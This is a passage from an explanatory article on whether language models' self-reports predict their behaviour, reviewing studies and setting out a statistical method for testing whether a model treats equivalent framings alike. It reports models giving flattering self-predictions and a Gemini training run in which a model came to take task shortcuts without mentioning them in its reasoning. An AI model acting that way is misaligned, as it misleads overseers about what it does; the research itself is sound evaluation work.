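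A correct prediction can also come with an incorrect explanation. For example, the decision model Jev chose the sure option under either wording in almost every run. A prediction that it would do so would almost always have been right, but a claim that the wording had no effect would have been wrong, because the wording greatly changed the probabilities behind those choices.

### Predicting behaviour

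In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, sycophancy, general capability, cheating on tasks, misuse, lying under pressure, and behaviour as agents. They tested twelve model entries from six developers. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

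Each evaluation has several conditions, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model showed the behaviour being tested in each one. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model then predicted its own rate for each condition. Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0.

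The table gives the average correlations. "Exact items" means that the model making the prediction saw the questions used to measure the behaviour.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's report about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Model's report about itself, with its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
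| Another model's prediction, from the same record | 0.28 |
| Model's report about itself, with the exact items | 0.24 |
| Model's report about AI agents in general, with the exact items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' reports about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Direct self-report was almost useless. In the sycophancy evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject, but its measured rates varied between subjects.

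The table shows that the models did just as well when Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general", so the figure of 0.24 need not reflect even modest self-knowledge. A model can evidently make a fair prediction by reading the questions and thinking about how AI systems usually respond to them, which an outsider could do too.

An average of several predictions contains less random error than a single prediction, so the figure of 0.35 doesn't show that other models have better information about a model than it has about itself. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, using one model's predictions at a time. A model's predictions correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If the predictions had drawn on information specific to that model, they should have matched its behaviour much better than that of the others.

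A lack of distinctive behaviour to know about could explain why models did badly on the capability evaluation, where they largely agree about which subjects are hard and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. It is a weaker explanation for the evaluations of whether agents follow a policy, where that share was as high as 97%.

The models may have a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for the average behaviour of other models, predictions made with the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. Part of that correlation could come from reading the questions well, which doesn't require self-knowledge. The more advanced models did not report on themselves significantly better than the small ones, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

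None of the nine is a framing experiment. The closest is DiscrimEval, which measures how a model's decisions differ between demographic groups. There, direct self-report correlated with behaviour at −0.11. With the exact items, the correlation rose to 0.26, the same as for the question about AI agents in general.

### Flattering predictions

Asking a model about itself did change its predictions in one consistent way. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. In the capability evaluation, where a high score is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves, so they weren't simply giving low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, which makes it less reliable than their planned analyses.

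These studies did not include questions about whether wording would sway the model. But most people regard being swayed by wording as a fault, so a model's report is likely to understate it too.

### Training on a model's own record

If models predict their own behaviour poorly, a developer could try training them to do it better. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own measured behaviour. The training improved the models' predictions of the kind of behaviour in the records, but it also changed that behaviour.

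Suppose a hypothetical model gives way to users 40% of the time. Its developer trains it to report 40%, but the training also lowers the rate to 25%, so the report is no longer accurate. Training the model to report 25% may change the rate again. The developer needs a figure that is still true after the model has learned to report it, which Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem.

The gains were also narrow. Training a model to predict its rate in a condition improved those predictions, but not its predictions from the exact items. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations exists only in how the model responds to each one, and isn't stored anywhere in the model. If so, training can add a memorised figure but cannot connect the model's report to the rate itself. A net shift is a rate of this kind, since it depends on many answers in separate conversations.

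### Questionnaires and advice

Psychologists often measure people's dispositions with questionnaires, and researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. The models' answers predict their behaviour poorly, but this may be because the questions were written for people and cover the wrong traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by writing 300 questions about things that language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times.

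The models' self-reports were very stable and fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits. Language models rated all 2,500. The human and model ratings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings.

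Guardedness is the most informative trait because the human raters were most reliable about it. Its correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as much more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40. But with only 25 models, the margin of error for a single trait is wide, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

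A developer might save money by having language models, rather than people, check whether self-reports are accurate. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings of how models behaved, but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference could be due to chance, since it was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons. If it is real, a developer who used only model ratings would find more support for the self-reports than one who used human ratings.

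Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared language models' self-reports with the advice they give. They turned questionnaire statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotional regulation into statements about what a model recommends, and used these to build 2,262 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all ten people who judged the scenario preferred to wait.

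Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their advice, using only scenarios that divided human opinion. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the middle of a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action half the time, and the impulsive action may be sensible in scenarios that divide people. A stronger result is that a model's self-reported position relative to other models often failed to predict its relative position in behaviour, since that comparison doesn't depend on matching the two scales.

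### When stated preferences do predict choices

The size of the gap depends partly on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models. Each model stated its preferences by comparing pairs of values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and revealed them by choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set such values against each other. Each method produced a ranking of 16 values, and the study calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

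When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation varied widely between models. For Llama-3.1-405B it was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. A forced choice makes a model pick between values it may rank about the same. Leaving out those comparisons keeps the preferences strong enough to affect its choices in the dilemmas.

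Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to about zero or below for many models. These models gave so many neutral answers that few choices remained to build a ranking from. So a researcher could report a large gap, a small gap or no relationship for the same model, depending on which answers were allowed.

A correlation of 0.7 is good evidence that a model's stated preferences can help predict its choices. But it doesn't establish self-knowledge, because Mahajan and colleagues had no comparison like Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general. If most models favour truthfulness, a model could rank its own values correctly by describing a typical AI assistant.

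Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking into its prompt before it faced the dilemmas. A few models' choices moved closer to their rankings, but many moved further away, including those of every Claude model tested. Reminding a model of what it has affirmed therefore does not reliably make it act accordingly.

An evaluator who asks a model whether it would answer two framings alike should allow "it depends" as a response, so that a model with no settled answer isn't forced to make a prediction. Even a model with a well-founded preference may answer the two framings differently. It may rank saving lives above every other value and still choose the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.

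### Detecting changes to internal states

Some experiments do show models reporting facts about their own internal states. They use a method that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025. Researchers measure how a model's activations for a concept, such as bread, differ from its activations for neutral text. They then add that difference to the activations while the model is reading something else, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought.

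In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.8% of the trials that contained one and in none of the others. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts, which may hide some of their ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the activation pattern that produces refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Self-reports can therefore understate what a model can detect, as well as overstate it.

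Models are much worse at identifying an injected concept than at detecting that something was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best injection point, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any point. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Some reports of detection may also come from the injection disturbing the model in a general way. At one setting where the main result held, injection led the same model to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

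This ability is of little use for detecting framing effects. A model can detect an injection because the injection makes its activations inconsistent with the text in its context. A framing is part of that text. The sentence "400 people will die" produces the activations it normally produces, so the model has nothing unusual to detect, even if the sentence pushes it towards the gamble.

A framing effect is also a difference between a model's responses in two separate conversations, and the model has access to only one of them. While it processes the deaths version, its activations contain no record of how it would respond to the lives-saved version. If it also wrote out and answered the lives-saved version, that wouldn't show how it responds to that version alone, because both framings would then be in its context.

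The best evidence for knowledge of this second kind comes from Binder and colleagues. As Lederman and Mahowald describe it, a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's outputs did. The models had been trained for the task, and the predictions concerned properties of single responses. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own responses to single prompts, and the models got better at this but not at predicting their general tendencies.

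### Explaining an answer afterwards

People also explain their choices without knowing what caused them, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the rightmost pair. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a general theory of what would make someone choose that way, much as an observer would.

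Lederman and Mahowald think this account resembles their own results, in which a model correctly detects that something is unusual and then makes up what it was. Blandfort and Pawar's results also resemble it, because a model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general.

A false explanation of a framing effect can be hard to recognise because the stated reason may be a good one. A model that chooses the sure programme might write that it prefers to guarantee 200 survivors. The sure programme guarantees 200 survivors under both wordings, so this preference can't explain why the same model gambles when it reads about deaths. Only a comparison of its answers under the two wordings would show that something else influenced its choice.

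### Reports that depend on the question

Framing also affects self-reports. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked OLMo 2, a small open model, whether it was conscious, repeating each version of the question 25 times.

| Question | Denied it | Asserted it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 23 | 2 |
| Asked for one word, without hedging | 15 | 9 |
| Told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 6 | 19 |

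An instruction to ignore guidelines may suggest that the developer has hidden the true answer, so the last row isn't a fair test of consistency. Asking for one word is a better test because it gives no hint about which answer is right, and it still changed many answers.

Šekrst also traced where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a proxy for OLMo 2's pretraining data, and between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in the example conversations later used to train it as an assistant. These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so their answers may be less stable than those of the large models people use.

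Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence of an internal state only if it is about the system that produced it and the state helped cause it. "The wording did not affect me" could easily fail the second condition. A model that has learned to write that sentence whenever someone asks will write it whether or not the wording had an effect, so the sentence should not change an evaluator's estimate of whether it did. The same is true if a model has been trained to say that wording does affect it. Likewise, a system's affirmation that two framings are equivalent is not evidence that it treats them equivalently if consistent and inconsistent systems are equally likely to give it.

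Even the results of experiments on injected concepts depend on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that injected a concept early in a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distinguished conversations with and without an injection 50.1% of the time under one prompt, about the same as guessing, and 84% of the time under another. The best-performing prompt described the injection only vaguely and included meaningless filler text. A document explaining how a model might detect an injection helped this model but reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An evaluator who tried only one prompt could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model.

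### Relying on self-reports and training them

A hospital might ask a model whether its advice would change if a patient gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. If the model answers no and the hospital accepts this, nobody runs the test that would have shown that the advice changes. The bias towards flattering self-reports makes this mistake more likely. It also distorts comparisons between models, because a buyer who relies on self-reports will tend to favour the model whose reports are most biased. Where nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking the model about AI agents in general, or using measurements from a similar model.

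Self-reports become even less reliable when developers train models to give the right ones. Consistency training can change how a model answers two framings, but rewarding the model for writing "I would answer these alike" might change only how often it writes that sentence.

An accident described by Google shows how a model's statements and its behaviour can diverge in training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa report that a penalty for taking shortcuts on tasks was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety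 & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Someone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

This was one small training run, separate from any model Google released, and written reasoning differs from a reply to an evaluator's question. But in a comparable Google run, where the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in the first run.

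## How to test whether a system treats two framings alike

To find out how a system treats two framings, an evaluator has to collect its answers to each. The procedure below is for language models, though most of it also works for people.

1. Write the framing pairs and check that they are equivalent, without relying on the system being tested.
2. Add control pairs, in which the two versions should get different answers.
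3. Put each version in a fresh context, with the same settings and instructions that the system will have in normal use.
4. Collect many answers to each version.
5. Vary the order of the options, so that each comes first half the time.
6. When all the answers are in, show the system both versions in a separate context and ask whether it should treat them the same way or differently.

Asking last whether the two framings are equivalent keeps that question from influencing the other answers of people, or of a chatbot that stores notes between conversations. The evaluator should ask about the control pairs too, to detect a system that answers "the same" about every pair.

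The evaluator also needs a reliable way to score the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording in seven models came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers as wrong when the model phrased them differently. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can ask for a single-letter answer and check by hand any reply that doesn't give one.

### Checking that the pairs are equivalent

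For a few framing pairs, the evaluator can look for a situation in which one description is true and the other false. With thousands of pairs, part of this work has to be automatic. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on questions about facts and mathematics, using the original wording and several paraphrases of each question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers kept those that passed three checks:

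- The paraphrase shared less than 80% of its words with the original.
- GPT-4.1-mini, in a separate prompt, judged that the two questions asked the same thing.
- Another model found that each version entailed the other.

Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the set of questions.

In a set of school maths problems, agreement with people was 92.4% and each problem had about eight paraphrases. If 7.6% of the paraphrases were faulty and the faults were independent, nearly half the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924⁸ ≈ 47%). When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, agreement rose to about 98%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share of problems where the original wording got a different grade from the most common one fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore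 have caused about half of that model's apparent inconsistency. They explain much less of the weaker models' inconsistency, because those models' rates hardly changed.

A mistake in a single template can affect a whole test. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied judges, which are language models that grade other models' work. They had withdrawn an earlier version of their test after finding, among other faults, that one wording reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that gave the same verdict under both wordings would have appeared to contradict itself.

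### Control pairs and known answers

The withdrawn test also listed the correct candidate first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" got a perfect score. Varying the order would have exposed the judge's poor accuracy, but not that its answers didn't depend on the question. In the disease problem, if each option comes first equally often, a model that always picks the first option will choose the sure programme half the time under both framings. Its net shift is zero, so it appears to treat them alike.

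Control pairs can detect a model that always picks option A, always picks the sure programme or always gambles. In one version, the sure programme saves exactly 200 people, while the gamble saves either 300 or 600. In the other, the sure programme again saves exactly 200, but the gamble saves either nobody or 100. Anyone who wants to save lives should gamble in the first version and choose the sure programme in the second, so a model that follows any of these fixed rules fails at least one version.

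Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used controls to check their method. They changed the patient's gender in medical case descriptions and asked two Llama models whether the patient was male. The answers changed in 87% and 96% of cases, so the method could detect a large effect. To check for false positives, they made the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer, and found little or no effect.

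It also helps to include some questions with known answers, because a model can be consistently wrong. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated hospital price data with a built-in price rise after a merger. Some prompts asked the model to determine the merger's effect, and others said the user wanted to show that prices had risen, or that they had not. Because Allen and Peterson knew the true effect, they could measure accuracy and stability separately. The models most accurate with the neutral prompt were often those whose estimates fell most when the user wanted to show no rise. However, these prompts aren't clearly equivalent, since "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices" could be a request for the best case for one side.

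### Separating framing from chance

The evaluator can calculate how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone. Suppose a model chooses the sure programme with probability *p* when it reads about lives saved and *q* when it reads about deaths. If the evaluator takes one answer to each framing, and the answers are independent, they disagree with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

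Two answers to the lives-saved version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two answers to the deaths version with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these is the part due to sampling:

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*²

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

*p*² − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*p* − *q*)²

For example, suppose the model chooses the sure programme 90% of the time under one framing and 60% under the other.

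| Comparison | Calculation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different framings | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 | 42% |
| Repeats of the same framing | (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 2 | 33% |
| Due to framing | (0.9 − 0.6)² | 9 points |

An evaluator who reported the 42% would greatly exaggerate the effect of framing on disagreement. But the corrected figure of 9 points can make a substantial shift look small, because it is the square of the net shift, which is 30 points (0.30² = 0.09).

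In the advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, recommendations disagreed 7.1% of the time between repeats of the same framing and 34.3% of the time between different framings, a difference of 27.2 percentage points. If the model gave only two different recommendations in each pair, the framing could have completely changed the recommendation in about 27% of pairs and had no effect on the rest. Or it could have shifted the probability of one recommendation by about 52 points in every pair (0.52² ≈ 0.27). To tell these apart, the evaluator needs enough repeats to estimate that probability under each framing, *p* and *q*, for each pair.

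Bellibatlu and colleagues make the same subtraction for 25 judges, each of which received 880 items under two differently worded instructions. Rewording added 18.1 points of disagreement when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and between 3.4 and 5.7 points on three tasks with two possible answers. Much of the gap comes from the wider scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent answers. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the added disagreement fell from 18.1 points to 7.4.

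The correction can make a very random model look less sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then inside an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out tasks. On the coherence task, the harness raised disagreement between the wordings from 20.8% to 44.0%. But it also raised disagreement between repeats from 0.2% to 31.6%, so the part attributed to wording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. Extra randomness tends to pull *p* and *q* towards each other, which shrinks the difference between them. Evaluators should therefore test a model in the setting where people will use it, and report how often its answers differ when the same wording is repeated.

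Some researchers compare the effect of a change in wording with the effect of ordinary paraphrasing, as well as with chance. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical exam questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence. These similar rates are not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Similarly, an evaluator who attributes a framing effect to the mention of death should check that other rewordings of about the same length have a smaller effect. This comparison isn't needed to show that a model violates description invariance, because the model already does so if a harmless paraphrase changes its answer more often than chance would.

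### Shifts that cancel out

Opposite shifts can cancel out across framing pairs, just as they can across people. Suppose that in a test of ten framing pairs, the lives-saved wording raises the rate of choosing the sure option by 30 points in five pairs and lowers it by 30 points in the other five. The average shift is zero, but the average of (*p* − *q*)² is 0.09, because squaring removes the sign.

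Average accuracy can hide changes in the same way. GPT-4o answered 79.2% of a set of harder maths problems correctly in the original wording. When Faghih and colleagues took the most common grade across all the wordings of each problem, the figure was again 79.2%. But the two grades differed for 9.7% of the problems. Since every answer was either right or wrong and the totals matched, about 5% of the problems must have changed from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right.

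An evaluator should therefore report the shift for each pair, or at least the average absolute shift. The signed average is still useful for checking whether a wording pushes a model in a particular direction.

### How small a difference is small enough

Failing to find a statistically significant difference doesn't show that a system treats two framings alike. Suppose a model chooses the sure programme in 30 of 50 runs under one framing and 22 of 50 under the other. The observed net shift is 16 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 35. The result isn't significant because the test has too few runs, and the true shift could be very large. In *JudgeSense*, 36 of the 87 usable results for individual judges and tasks were smaller than the smallest effect the test could reliably detect.

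Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that two different prompts will almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so even a trivial difference will be statistically significant in a large enough test.

An equivalence test avoids both problems. Before collecting any answers, the evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest shift that would be acceptable. With a margin of 10 points, the system passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for *p* − *q* lies between −10 and +10. A system whose true shift is 10 points or more then has at most about a 5% chance of passing. With *n* answers to each framing, the interval extends on either side of the observed shift by about

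1.645 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* )

This is widest when *p* and *q* are near 0.5. The table gives the results for that case.

| Answers per framing | Interval extends by | Largest observed shift that passes | Chance of passing if the true shift is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.2 points | 1.8 points | 28% |
| 500 | 5.2 points | 4.8 points | 87% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 points | 6.3 points | over 99% |

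With 200 answers per framing, even a perfectly consistent model usually wouldn't pass. That result wouldn't show that the model is inconsistent, so the evaluator needs a third verdict for inconclusive cases.

Chandramouli and Gernand used such a rule in their experiment with information cards. They called a model "swayed" if its net shift was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero, "within threshold" if the whole interval was inside 10 points, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They collected 120 answers per framing and used a 95% interval, which is harder to fit inside the margin. When models could open cards, 10 of the 18 results were swayed, 6 were inconclusive and only 2 were within the threshold. GPT-4.1 was within the threshold, with a shift of 4 points and an interval that reached 9.4. This was possible with only 120 answers per framing because it chose the sure option nearly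 every time, and rates near 100% vary less than rates near 50%.

The choice of margin can decide the result. Of Chandramouli and Gernand's 24 results, including the runs without cards, none would have passed with a margin of 5 points and six would have passed with 15. The margin should depend on what is at stake. A 10-point shift in medical advice means the wording changes the recommendation for at least one patient in ten, which a hospital might reasonably consider too many.

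### Reporting affirmation and treatment together

Once the evaluator has a verdict on each framing pair, she can compare it with what the system affirmed. Suppose she tests a model on 100 equivalent pairs, using 1,000 answers to each framing and a margin of 10 points. She then shows the model each pair ten times in separate contexts, and counts the pair as affirmed if the model usually answers that it should treat the two framings the same way. Eight pairs are undecided. The other 92 come out as follows.

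| | Treated alike | Treated differently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Not affirmed | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 57 | 35 | 92 |

The key figure is the inconsistency rate among affirmed pairs. The model treated the two framings differently in 30 of the 84 pairs it affirmed as equivalent, or 36%. The rate across all 92 pairs is 35 / 92, or 38%, so knowing that the model affirmed a pair hardly changes the estimated chance that it treats the framings differently.

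If the evaluator had reported only the totals, that the model affirmed 84 pairs as equivalent and treated 35 pairs differently, the number of pairs it did both with could have been anything from 27 to 35. Frisch's results for the disease problem leave the same kind of uncertainty.

She should also report the eight undecided pairs. If the model affirmed all of them, the true rate among affirmed pairs is between 30/92 (33%) and 38/92 (41%), depending on how it treats them. With only 84 decided pairs, the estimate for similar pairs also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

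Faghih and colleagues' data nearly provide this figure for a real model. GPT-4.1-mini approved every paraphrase they kept and was also one of the models they tested. The table shows how often its answers to the different wordings of a question did not all get the same grade.

| Questions | Share with conflicting grades |
|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 18.0% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 25.3% |
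| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 15.9% |
| Harder maths problems (MATH-500) | 7.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini often affirmed that two questions asked the same thing and then got one right and the other wrong, or attempted only one. Random sampling explains little of this, because the researchers set the model to choose the most probable token each time. The figures don't give the rate for a single pair of wordings, since a question with eight paraphrases has many chances to produce a conflict. Some of the paraphrases were faulty. The questions were also about facts rather than choices between gains and losses.

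### Prompts that people rated equivalent

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues asked people whether prompts were equivalent, then tested whether models treated them alike. They wrote five versions of the instructions for each kind of judging task. In one version, the question is "Is the response understandable?" In another, it is whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Three people rated each pair of versions on whether they required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

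The researchers then gave the versions to five language models and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When a model received the same prompt five times, kappa averaged 0.89. When the wording changed, kappa fell sharply, to 0.24 according to the paper's text or 0.40 according to the averages in its results table. Ten human annotators given the same varied instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

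Changing the instructions could also change which model ranked highest. When a judge ranked four models on how correctly they answered reading questions, 43.3% of the positions changed between one version of the instructions and another. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. In one test of dialogue quality, however, the ranking never changed.

Some of the prompts may not be equivalent. A response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could reasonably answer yes to one question and no to the other. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that the longer wording may set a higher standard. The best reason to think this isn't the whole explanation is that human annotators worked from the same instructions and still largely agreed.

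GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, two of the judges, also rated how similar the prompts were, with average scores of 79% and 81%. The kappas for their verdicts across the different wordings were only 0.42 and 0.47. A similarity rating is weaker than an affirmation of equivalence, but someone relying on these ratings would have had little warning of how much the verdicts changed.

### What the test can miss

Passing the test shows only that a system treats the two framings alike in the pairs tested. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's net shift differed by 35 to 48 points between paraphrases of the same scenarios when it could open cards. A thousand more answers to one wording wouldn't have revealed this. The evaluator needs many different pairs, preferably drawn at random from the kinds of questions users ask. If a system treats the framings alike in all 60 of 60 randomly drawn pairs,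 the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 5% of similar pairs. This doesn't extend to other kinds of pairs, such as those in another language or from longer conversations.

A model may also identify the prompts as a test, especially if they use the famous disease problem. Evaluators can reduce this risk by writing new scenarios and presenting them as ordinary requests. If the results for these scenarios differ greatly from those for the disease problem, the disease problem results are a poor guide to everyday use.

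Testing on this scale can be expensive. The invented example requires 200,000 answers, not counting any in which the model is asked whether the framings are equivalent. Allen and Peterson ran each prompt 30 times for most models but only 15 times for the Gemini models, because each Gemini run cost about 50 times as much. If the answer is a single letter and the developer makes the model's token probabilities available, the evaluator can read *p* and *q* directly instead of estimating them from many samples. Yang and colleagues did this with open models, but it isn't possible with many commercial models and doesn't work for long answers.

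The evaluator can also save money by starting with a few hundred answers and collecting more only for undecided pairs. She has to plan this in advance and use a stricter interval at each stage. If she checks after every answer and stops as soon as the interval fits inside the margin, too many inconsistent systems will pass by luck.

### What affirmations are useful for

Affirmations can help an evaluator find framing pairs to test. A language model can write thousands of paraphrases and discard those it classifies as different questions, as GPT-4.1-mini did, and people can then check a sample. It is better to use a different model from the one being tested, so that the tested model's mistakes don't determine which pairs are included. When the tested model denies that a pair is equivalent, the evaluator should check the pair again, because the framings may really differ.

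Asking a system whether two framings are equivalent also helps explain why it treats them differently. If it says they are not equivalent, it may have misunderstood one of them. If it says they are, the evaluator can check whether it answers consistently when shown both framings together.

Zhang and colleagues ran a check of this kind on three models. With conversational prompts, the models changed their recommendation between framings 34.2% of the time. When the researchers told the models to work out the complementary probability and base their advice on both, the rate fell to 22.8%. When the prompt itself stated both probabilities in a common form, the rate fell to 6.7%, about the same as the 7.1% for repeats of one framing. Stating both probabilities also makes the two prompts much more alike, so the rate would fall somewhat even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before.
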